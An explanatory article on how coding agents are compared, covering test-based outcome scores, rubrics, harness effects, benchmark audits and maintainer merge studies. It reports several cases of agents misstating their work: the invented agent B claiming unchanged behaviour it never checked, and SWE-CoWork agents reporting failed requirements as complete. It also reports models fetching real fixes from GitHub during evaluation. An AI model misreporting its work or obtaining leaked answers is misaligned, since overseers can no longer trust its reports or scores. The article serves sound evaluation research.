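# Fixed, checkable rubrics and outcome scores for comparing coding agents

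## What is scored when two coding agents are compared

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads and edits a codebase, runs commands and returns the changed version. Developers, buyers and researchers compare agents by giving them the same tasks and scoring the results, usually in one of two ways. An outcome score depends only on the final state of the work, most often on whether designated tests pass. A rubric score depends on how many written criteria the work meets. The rubric consists of those criteria and the rules for turning verdicts on them into a number.

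A language model by itself only produces text. Separate software, called the harness (or scaffold in many papers), sends the model its instructions, runs the commands the model outputs and feeds the results back. Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands are harnesses. A model and its harness together form a coding system. A task is a request plus a snapshot of a codebase, and a run is one attempt by one coding system at one task. Each run produces a patch (the code change) and a record containing the messages, tool calls, tool outputs and final files. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for run and "transcript" or "trajectory" for record.

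### A small example

In an invented example, the command-line tool `tally` counts the lines in text files and prints one row per file, with the name followed by the count. The request is to add a `--json` option that prints the counts as JSON and to leave the default output unchanged, because other scripts read it. Coding systems A and B get this request and the same snapshot of the code.

A's patch is short. The new option works, and plain `tally` prints exactly what it printed before. A adds no tests and doesn't change the README. A's record shows that it ran plain `tally` before and after the edit and compared the two outputs.

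B does more work. It moves all the printing into a shared function, adds the option, writes three tests for it and documents it in the README. The rewrite also puts a header row above the default output, which breaks any script that reads the first row as a file name. B's tests all pass, but they cover only `--json`. B never ran plain `tally` after the change, yet it says in its closing message that existing behaviour is unaffected.

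The person who set the task has two designated tests that neither system can see. One parses the JSON, and the other compares the default output with a stored copy. A passes both and B fails the comparison, so an all-or-nothing outcome score gives A 1 and B 0. The same patches can also be scored on a rubric with four criteria: the option works, the default output is unchanged, the patch includes tests for the option, and the README documents it. A meets two of these and B meets three, so B is ahead on a plain count. If the default-output criterion is a blocker, meaning that failing it sets the whole score to zero, A is ahead again.

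### Why the unit is the whole coding system

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* that the percentage leaderboards often list beside a model's name shouldn't be read as a fact about the model alone. They collected nine entries that used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, from the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with hidden tests. Success rates ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a harness named ForgeCode. The harness is the obvious candidate for explaining the 22-point gap, but nine organisations built the harnesses and some may have tuned theirs to the benchmark, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap would remain on other work.

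Controlled experiments give less uniform results. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three small open-weight models in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. For a given model, the best and worst harness were 28 to 44 points apart, and the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model. SWE-agent, for instance, resolved 22 tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next and 51 with GLM-4.7-Flash, where it tied for first place. Each pairing had only one run per task, and two of the harnesses ran with parts of their validation switched off, which probably widens the range.

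Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran the same system with nothing changed, a control that most of this work lacks. On 45 hard tasks, a rerun flipped the result on 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also flipped 13%, while swapping the model flipped 26%. None of their three production harnesses led consistently across seven models, but particular pairings of harness and model still mattered a good deal. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found pass rates within 8 points across three harnesses, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40.

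So the harness effect is sometimes very large and sometimes indistinguishable from noise, and its size can't be predicted from the model's name. For a buyer choosing between two leading models, the harness matters at least as much as the model. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in each of five harnesses, on everyday assistant tasks rather than coding. The median spread was 47.9 points across models and 8.3 across harnesses, but among the five best models those spreads were 7.9 and 9.6.

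*AI Harness Engineering* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) treats a system's capability as a function of the model, the harness, the software environment and the mix of tasks. It doesn't specify the function's form, so the function is mainly useful as a list of what an evaluator has to hold fixed or report.

In their position paper, Gorinova and colleagues distinguish the agent harness, which runs a model with tools on a single task, from what they call the system harness. The system harness turns larger goals into tasks, assigns each task to one or more agents, manages the codebase they work on, and routes their output through tests, reviewers and eventually production incidents. Their example is NS2, a system they built at the company Tessl, in which a product-manager agent splits a feature request into smaller issues, other agents implement them in separate sessions, and reviewing agents decide whether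 the work moves forward. They argue that benchmarks test at the level of the agent harness, while large-scale agentic coding happens at the level of the system harness.

In the `tally` case, a reviewing agent might well have caught B's header row before anyone merged it. Scoring B's patch tests the agent, while scoring what reaches the main branch after review would test the system around it, and B might do fine there. The paper objects that scores mix the model with everything else, that grading against one reference solution marks down other valid ones, and that a developer can't tell from a single end-to-end number which component to fix. It proposes that every leaderboard entry disclose its harness and environment and include at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes. It reports no experiment of its own, and it accepts that end-to-end scores reflect real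 use but objects to having nothing else. "Harness" without an adjective means the agent harness, as in most of the literature.

### From tasks to a ranking

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) compares nineteen models on 60 tasks written by senior engineers. Each task consists of a codebase snapshot and a deliberately underspecified request, such as "Make this faster". Each model attempted every task three times, using its developer's own harness where the benchmark supported one and OpenCode otherwise. A grader then judged each run on every criterion in the task's hidden rubric, and a run passed only if it met all the criteria of the two highest severities.

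The aggregate is an average of averages. With *N* tasks, *m* runs per task and $c_i$ passing runs on task *i*,

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{m}.$$

This number determines the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 came first at 52.2%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 46.1%. Heiner and colleagues put the 95% interval around a 50% pass rate at about ±7.3 points even under optimistic assumptions (180 independent attempts at equally hard tasks), so the order of those three is weak evidence of which agent is better. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over its predecessor, Fable 5.1, is stronger evidence because it is much larger than that margin.

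The reason for three runs rather than one is that the same system doesn't reliably give the same result on the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their configurations ten times over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass. Some randomness remained even with the model's sampling temperature set to zero, which in theory removes it. Their power analysis, as reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), calls for about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and four times as many, about 36, to detect a 1-point gain.

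*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a small example of how such a comparison can mislead. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, including a lead of 0.300 on one task. After three runs per configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035, with an interval that included zero, and the lead on that one task was zero.

Evaluators also choose whether to average results over repeated attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues report that one system solved 34.4% of tasks on a first attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. The 52.9% figure matters to someone who can easily check the work and retry, while the 15.5% figure matters to someone who lets the agent work unattended.

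Evaluators make less visible choices earlier, when they decide which runs to count. Liu and Han had to discard early runs because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had web access and fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their trials. Evaluators differ in how they treat runs that hit a limit. Heiner and colleagues discard and repeat runs that reach their five-hour limit, while Liu and Han score runs that reach a limit like any others, and most of those fail. In the pairing where OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points, 34 of its roughly 445 runs ended because a response hit the output cap, and 33 of those failed. Excluding those 34 runs would have raised OpenCode's pass rate from about 70% to about 76% and removed most of the gap.

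### What is graded, how, and against criteria settled when

Whether a score is objective or subjective, whether it comes from a test or an opinion, and whether it covers the result or the process are three independent questions. People tend to combine them when they describe outcome scores as objective tests of the result and rubric scores as subjective opinions about the process.

A grader can score the final code or the course of the run. Anthropic advises evaluators, in most cases, to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer didn't foresee. The argument for scoring the run is that it contains information the final code lacks. *AgentLens* (2026) sorted 1,136 passing runs by the quality of their process and classed 122 (10.7%) as lucky passes, which reached a correct patch by a weak route. *What Resolve Rate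 Hides* (2026) likewise treats pass or fail as a coarse signal and compares how agents searched, edited and validated. A lucky pass hardly matters when deciding whether to merge that patch today. It might matter when choosing a system to use for the next year, if weak routes fail more often than sound ones on later tasks, but a count of lucky passes alone doesn't establish that.

Grading the course of a run also requires a rule that people apply consistently, which is difficult. Zhong and Zhu gave an agent a small login bug with requirements much like those of the `tally` task. The fix had to reject an empty password and keep two existing behaviours as they were. They ran the agent once at each of four levels of harness support. All four patches worked, and the runs with more support left more detailed records. The written rule reserves "verified" for runs with a verification protocol. The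 run with the least support had none, yet their table lists it as a verified success and the two middle runs as unverified.

A grader can run code or rely on the judgement of a person or model, and both methods are used to score results as well as the process behind them. For example, a script can check the process by searching the record for a required tool call, as in one of Anthropic's sample configurations. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) have a model judge the result by marking a list of criteria from the task description and the patch alone, without running any code or seeing the record.

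| | Verdict by execution | Verdict by judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Final state** | SWE-bench's designated tests | The patch-only rubrics of Gerek and colleagues |
| **Course of the run** | A script that checks the record for required tool calls | OctoBench, a coding benchmark whose rubrics cover the whole record |

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes the OctoBench rubrics as a way to catch unsafe steps that functional tests might overlook. Some graders fit more than one category in the table. For example, the grader in *sudo L7* is a model that reads the record, runs the code itself and uses test output as evidence for its verdicts.

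Comparisons also differ in when their criteria were set. In SWE-bench, the tests come from the human-written change that originally closed the issue, so they predate every run but also reflect that one solution. Gerek and colleagues have an agent write the rubric before any patch is judged, using the codebase as it stood before the fix. *sudo L7* used many trial attempts to check whether each rubric covered the range of responses, and since launch it has reworded about half of its requests and tidied its rubrics. Its criteria are fixed within each edition of the leaderboard but can change between editions. The timing does not depend on whether a score is an outcome score or a rubric score, since an evaluator can add a test after seeing the patches as easily as a rubric criterion.

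Fixed, checkable rubrics and outcome scores overlap a good deal. A test suite is a list of criteria written in code. SWE-bench, for example, requires a patch to fix the failing tests without breaking the passing ones, which amounts to a rubric in which failing any one criterion fails the patch. Rubrics can also be turned into code. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office work, experts wrote scoring rubrics, coding agents turned them into programs that check the finished files, and the experts corrected the result line by line. The score of Gerek and colleagues is both a rubric score and an outcome score, because it depends only on the patch.

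In the `tally` case, "the default output is unchanged" is both a rubric criterion and an assertion in the test suite, and A and B get the same verdict on it either way. The two scores differ on the tests and the README, which the rubric mentions but the designated tests don't check. Neither the rubric nor the test suite covers B's false statement that existing behaviour was unaffected. To catch it, a grader would need a criterion about the closing message and would have to check the message against what the code does.

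## Scoring by outcome: what passing tests shows and what it misses

Most outcome scores for coding agents follow the procedure of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with a resolved issue, which is a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub. A pull request resolved the issue by proposing a code change, which the project's maintainers reviewed before merging it. That pull request provides a working fix, called the reference patch or gold patch, and the tests its author added or edited to check the fix.

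### How a patch becomes a verdict

The evaluator scores one run in five steps.

1. The evaluator restores the codebase to its state just before the human fix and gives the agent that snapshot and the text of the issue. The agent doesn't see the tests.
2. The agent edits the code and submits a patch.
3. The evaluator applies the patch to the snapshot, adds the test files from the human pull request, and sets everything up in a container, a packaged software environment that is the same for every submission.
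4. The evaluator runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch, so they check whether the agent fixed the issue. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch, so they check whether the agent broke anything that used to work.
5. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes.

Write $F_i$ for the fail-to-pass tests of task *i*, $P_i$ for its pass-to-pass tests, and $r(t)$ for the result of test *t* (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). The verdict on a task is a product, and the resolve rate is the average verdict over *N* tasks:

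$$v_i=\prod_{t\,\in\,F_i\cup P_i} r(t), \qquad \text{resolve rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i .$$

Because the verdict is a product, a single failure makes it zero, however many other tests pass. In the `tally` example, the test that parses the JSON is fail-to-pass and the test that compares the default output is pass-to-pass, so B gets the same 0 as a system that submitted nothing.

The best-known version of the benchmark is SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software engineers independently checked each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unfair tests and vague issue descriptions in 2024, and the 500 tasks that passed became SWE-bench Verified.

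### What a passing test is good for

A test result is evidence about what the code does, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust the agent's closing message or form an opinion of its code. The tests are also the same for every system, so a grader can't be more lenient with one system's patch than with another's.

The verdict is mostly repeatable, but some tests give different results when rerun, and others depend on the operating system or Python version. For its benchmark page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

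Tests are also easy to reuse. METR's *Research Update*, a 2025 study by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives the usual reasons: tests run quickly, work on any new system and need no manual review. Tests can rescore old patches too. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) ran modified tests on 2,186 stored patches to see how past leaderboard entries would change if some of the tests were less strict. This required no new agent runs, whereas an evaluator who relied on human reviewers would have had to hire them again to rescore the patches.

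### Tests that are too narrow or too wide

A test can pass work that doesn't meet the task (a false accept) or fail work that does (a false reject). False rejects are harder to establish. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, a wrong patch that passes proves the test is weak, but a patch that fails may be right or wrong, and someone has to judge it against a request written in ordinary English.

Most of the known false rejects arise because the benchmark applies tests written for one fix to every other fix. A narrow test requires an implementation detail that the request leaves open. Suppose the hidden tests for `tally` imported a function called `to_json` because the developer who added the option wrote one. A's option works, but A would fail without a function of that name. A wide test checks behaviour that nobody requested. The tests for `tally` would be wide if the original pull request had also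 added a `--csv` option and the tests covered both options.

OpenAI gives an example of each. The issue in pylint-4551 is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to show the types declared in type hints. The human fix included a new function, `get_annotation`, which is not mentioned in the issue. The test file imports that function by name, so a patch without it fails with an import error before any test runs. In the sympy-18199 issue, a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic misses the root zero in certain cases. The pull request fixed that and two other issues with the same function, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

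These examples come from an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. The audit covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked anything they flagged. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests, and 5.1% had other problems.

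The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, though people sometimes quote it as if it covered the whole benchmark. Models fail tasks with impossible tests, so these tests are likely to be more common among the tasks a model fails than in the full set. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and gives no figure for the 362 that o3 solved reliably. Those 82 tasks still matter a great deal when comparing top scores, because the best published score at the time, 80.9%, left about 95 tasks unresolved.

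Some systems solve the faulty tasks, so these tasks don't limit every system's score equally. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, django-14725, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of Django, a web framework. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. All three reproduced the reference patch or the exact wording of the task for at least some tasks. A narrow test may therefore pass a system that has seen the fix while failing a competent one that hasn't. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

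### How common the faults are

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), after an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. Investigator agents examined each task several times with access to the codebase, so they could run the tests and check whether nearby code settled an apparent ambiguity. A researcher then made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers assessed each task from the request, the tests and the reference patch before looking at the automated analysis. In the agent review, 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were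 judged broken, compared with 249 (34.1%) in the engineers' review. OpenAI's estimate of roughly 30% lies between the two.

Unlike the 59.4%, this is an estimate for the whole public benchmark. It still depends on the filter, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The two reviews also disagreed fairly often about what was wrong with a task, with the engineers' labels matching the agents' in 74% of cases.

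OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. It now calls narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second new name places the fault in the prompt rather than the test, but an evaluator could correct either by deleting the assertion or telling the agent about the requirement. Misleading prompts point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. Low-coverage tests produce false accepts because they check too little of the feature, so an incomplete patch can pass. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

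Aggarwal and Hu looked for overspecified tests, both narrow and wide, in every task of both benchmarks. They gave two language models the request and the tests, without the codebase or the reference patch, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both models answered no. On tasks whose status was known from earlier human audits and agent results, this method correctly flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The sound tasks used to check the method all came from Verified, so the rate of wrong flags on Pro is unknown.

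On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best public submissions resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. False rejects would produce this gap, but so would task difficulty, if harder tasks are flagged more often. So Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the suspect requirements and reran the failed patches. A loosened test suite counted as valid only if it still failed the original code and passed both the reference patch and the patches that had already succeeded. Of the 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests on flagged tasks, 61% passed the loosened tests.

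Loosening any test lets more patches through, including bad ones. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed as well. Most of those came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches they inspected had missed a related case that the deleted requirement had covered. So the 61% is best read as an upper limit on how many of these patches were wrongly rejected. One of the loosened tests accepts any absolute path that mentions `pylint`, including wrong ones.

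Some tests are too weak and accept wrong patches. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. Resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified are therefore pushed too low by overly strict tests and too high by weak ones, and there is no particular reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

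### Wrong levels and usable rankings

A comparison doesn't need correct levels. Let $C_s$ be the share of tasks on which system *s* submits a correct patch, $a_s$ the share on which it gets a false accept, and $r_s$ the share on which it gets a false reject. Its resolve rate is

$$R_s = C_s + a_s - r_s,$$

and the difference between systems A and B is

$$R_A-R_B=(C_A-C_B)+(a_A-a_B)-(r_A-r_B).$$

If test errors affect A's and B's scores equally, the last two brackets are zero and the difference between the scores is correct, even though both scores are wrong. The ranking is wrong only when the errors favour the weaker system by more than the real difference between the two.

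The ranking held in a case reported by Ding (2026) in *What the Specification Did Not Say*. Ding audited SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones and 35 published runs, for tests that depend on a name or file path that the description doesn't state and an agent couldn't infer. Of the 98 milestones, 25 had such tests. A build unit is a piece of code that compiles, or fails to compile, as a whole. Build units containing one of these tests failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one.

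The 32-point difference could be partly because the affected units are harder in other ways. But Ding has more direct evidence that the hidden names cause failures. Withholding one such name from the reference solution, which is known to be good, stopped the tests from compiling in 126 of 128 cases. Removing the affected tests left the leaderboard's ranking largely unchanged, but scores did shift within individual repositories, and the affected tests favoured agents that reproduce the original project's names. That bias is a reason for some caution, because more runs won't average it away.

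Aggarwal and Hu's results are less reassuring. If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as resolved, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank, by up to ten places. SWE-ABS's stronger tests changed the rank of all 30.

These findings are compatible, because the top scores on SWE-bench Verified are close together. A submission that trails its neighbour by 10 tasks, or 2 points, moves ahead if it gains 45 tasks from the loosened tests and the neighbour gains 33. Many of those ranks were already insecure, since Bjarnason and colleagues saw an unchanged system's score vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points from one run to another. But the largest and smallest gains in the top 30 differ by 27 tasks, or 5.4 points, so false rejects on that scale couldn't produce or hide a 20-point lead.

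Faulty tests can make scores inaccurate while leaving a wide gap between two systems intact. The scores are probably still good enough for choosing between systems 15 points apart, but they are too unreliable for choosing between systems 2 points apart or estimating what share of a project's bugs an agent will fix.

How a benchmark was made roughly indicates how bad the problem will be. Ding checked four more benchmarks and found a third or more of the tasks affected where the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model. Almost none were affected where people had screened the tasks for this fault or written them to go with their tests. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that operators should publish their audit results, the hidden requirements they know the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner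 subset. The second score would be the most useful for comparing two systems, because a lead that disappears on the cleaner tasks was probably a product of the tests. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page, which warns readers but doesn't show which scores to discount.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Even tests that correctly identify a working fix don't cover everything a maintainer considers before merging a patch, such as whether it includes its own tests, whether it is documented, and whether the next developer will be able to read it. A's patch for `tally` works, but it has no tests and leaves the README out of date, so many projects would send it back. A's pass is a false accept if the task was to deliver a change that's ready to merge, but it is correct if the task was to add a working option.

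METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one patch per task, leaving out runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. None of the 15 remaining patches was fit to merge without changes.

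The reviewers looked for five kinds of failure, and a patch had to avoid all of them. Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, so the table gives counts for those four.

| Failure | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
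| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 2 of 4 |

The tests worked as intended in the first row, where passing and failing patches differ sharply. In the other rows the two groups look similar, although four patches are too few to establish that. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them weren't the projects' maintainers.

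METR gives several other caveats. Both projects have unusually high standards, and an agent might do better in a codebase that doesn't require thorough documentation. METR chose issues whose human fix came with tests, so these issues may be more clearly defined than most. The agent was also basic, and better instructions might have prevented some of the failures. For example, an agent that omits documentation may well write it when told to.

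In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, all projects in SWE-bench Verified. They used GitHub's normal review tools and either accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. METR told them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. Their decisions therefore don't reflect the one fault that all four passing patches in the earlier study shared.

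### The baseline of human patches

Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so some rejections reflect the reviewer more than the patch. To measure this, METR slipped in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted about 68% of them, so a rejected AI patch does not by itself prove a fault in the agent.

METR corrects for this by dividing the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers wouldn't merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

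METR's intervals don't include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which is based on 47 patches and has a standard 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. The two published gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average merge rate of about 23%. With those averages, a baseline of 54% would reduce the gap to about 15 points, and one of 80% would raise it to about 29. So the size of the gap is a good deal less certain than its standard error suggests, but there is still a gap at both ends of the interval.

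The correction also assumes that reasons unrelated to quality lead maintainers to reject AI patches as often as human ones. The comparison may be uneven, because the human patches had originally been through review and revision, whereas the agents had one attempt. Reviewers may also have recognised a few changes that their own project had already merged. METR cautions against reading the study as a contest between people and models.

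The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches are more useful for comparing agents than the overall gap. They could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, because it broke other code, or because of its quality. They rejected some patches for the first two reasons, and those patches are false accepts however the task is interpreted. They rejected others only for style or for not following the project's conventions. Much of the progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker there than Anthropic's models. A resolve rate doesn't measure either difference, because every patch that passes scores 1.

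The evidence on progress over time is weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR includes only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score. METR calls the finding suggestive, and a stronger claim would be hard to justify.

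### The false rejects METR didn't find

METR mostly sent maintainers patches that had passed the tests and assumed the maintainers would have rejected the rest. To check this, it also had them review 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues. For only one issue (3.7%) did they find a valid patch that the tests had rejected. This seems hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and Hu, who got 61% of failed patches to pass by loosening the tests.

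Much of the difference probably arises because the studies used different patches and different standards. Aggarwal and Hu looked only at tasks with suspect tests, and at patches from the strongest submissions that had broken nothing else. METR's failed patches came from older models and from three projects, so more of them were probably wrong. METR also asked whether a maintainer would merge the patch, and a working fix with an untidy implementation fails that standard whether or not it passes the tests. A sample of 27 issues is also too small to rule out a much higher rate of false rejects. METR repeated its analysis using the 3.7% figure and got similar results. Repeating it with a higher figure would be useful, since every false reject that a maintainer would have merged narrows the gap.

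METR warns against inferring from a 60% benchmark score that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues unaided. It doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. It also doesn't say that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

### Newer models and whole assignments

The newest model in either METR study is more than a year old, and current systems are much stronger. Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 test recent models on larger tasks, but neither has maintainers decide whether to merge the results.

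*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 development assignments, each in a different real codebase. The agent joins a simulated company of 26 colleagues, each with their own responsibilities and limited knowledge. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words, and that the requirements that matter are spread across six colleagues on average, as well as a project board, documents, chat histories and old change requests. The agent has to ask for the requirements, resolve contradictions between them and write the code, which private tests then score.

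The best two of the eleven models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7 of the 101 assignments and GPT-6 Astra completed 8.

Both figures come from tests. One is the share of individual tests that passed, and the other is the share of assignments that the agent completed in full. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) presents the difference as a gap between passing tests and finishing the job, which makes it sound like METR's result. But these agents failed more than a third of the tests, while METR's patches had passed all their tests and still weren't acceptable.

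SWE-CoWork shows how much an outcome score depends on the rule for combining tests. With six independent requirements per assignment and a 63% chance of meeting each, an agent would complete about 6% of assignments (0.63 to the sixth power), which is close to the observed rate. But this calculation can't fully explain the low completion rate. When the agents got the complete requirements at the start, the pass rate on individual tests rose by about 16 points for GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving. At 79%, the same calculation predicts that GPT-6 Astra would complete about a quarter of its assignments, but the completion rate didn't change. Apparently, nearly every assignment contains something the agent gets wrong even when it has the complete requirements.

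A buyer can reach different conclusions about whether a change to a system helped, depending on whether they look at the share of tests passed or the share of tasks completed. Better requirements raised the share of tests passed by 16 points but did not raise the share of tasks completed. The share of tasks completed, which gives no credit for partial work, suits someone who will use the work without repairing it. The share of tests passed is more useful to a developer tracking progress, particularly when almost every system scores close to zero on complete tasks.

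The paper also shows where agents lost requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. It often didn't return to a question that someone had put off answering. Agents sometimes failed to implement requirements they had obtained, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests. The tests could expose these false reports only because the benchmark linked tests to individual requirements. The final verdict on the assignment would have been the same if the agent had admitted the failures.

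SWE-CoWork simulates the agent's colleagues, and real ones might volunteer what the agent forgot to ask, or be harder to reach. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Lv, 2026) instead has the agent work without colleagues, from a complete product requirement document for a mature business codebase. Its benchmark, PACE, has 43 tasks and checks each against a list of specific points in the code, 750 in total, which experts audited. Most of the eleven combinations of model and harness scored between 52.1 and 78.1, but the best of them, with GPT-5.6-Sol, delivered only 6 of the 43 tasks (14.0%) in full. Agents commonly built the individual components but failed to connect them to the rest of the system. Lv uses a list of points on the grounds that isolated tests give incomplete evidence of whether a change meets the business's requirements and fits the existing code.

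## Scoring by rubric: criteria, weights and blockers

A list of specific points like Lv's can also give some points more weight than others. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, describe a rubric as a set of criterion texts, a weight for each, and a scoring rule that combines the verdicts. The simplest scoring rule is the weighted share. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the work meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the criterion's weight. Then

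$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

which is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

The four criteria in the `tally` example need weights to produce a score. Suppose the task-setter gives 3 points each to the working option and the unchanged default output, 2 to the tests and 1 to the README. A and B then tie, with 6 points out of 9. To separate them, the task-setter adds a fifth criterion, worth 1 point, that the patch shouldn't duplicate the existing printing code. B passes because it moved the printing into a shared function, while A fails because it copied the printing loop and edited the copy.

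| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--json` works | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Default output is unchanged | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch includes tests for the option | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| README documents the option | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No duplicated printing code | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted share** | | **0.6** | **0.7** |

B wins, although its patch breaks other people's scripts. This ranking depends on the fifth criterion, which has the lowest weight on the list. The task-setter could just as reasonably have used that criterion to require that the patch be small. A's short patch would have met that requirement and B's rewrite would have failed it, so A would have won by 0.7 to 0.6.

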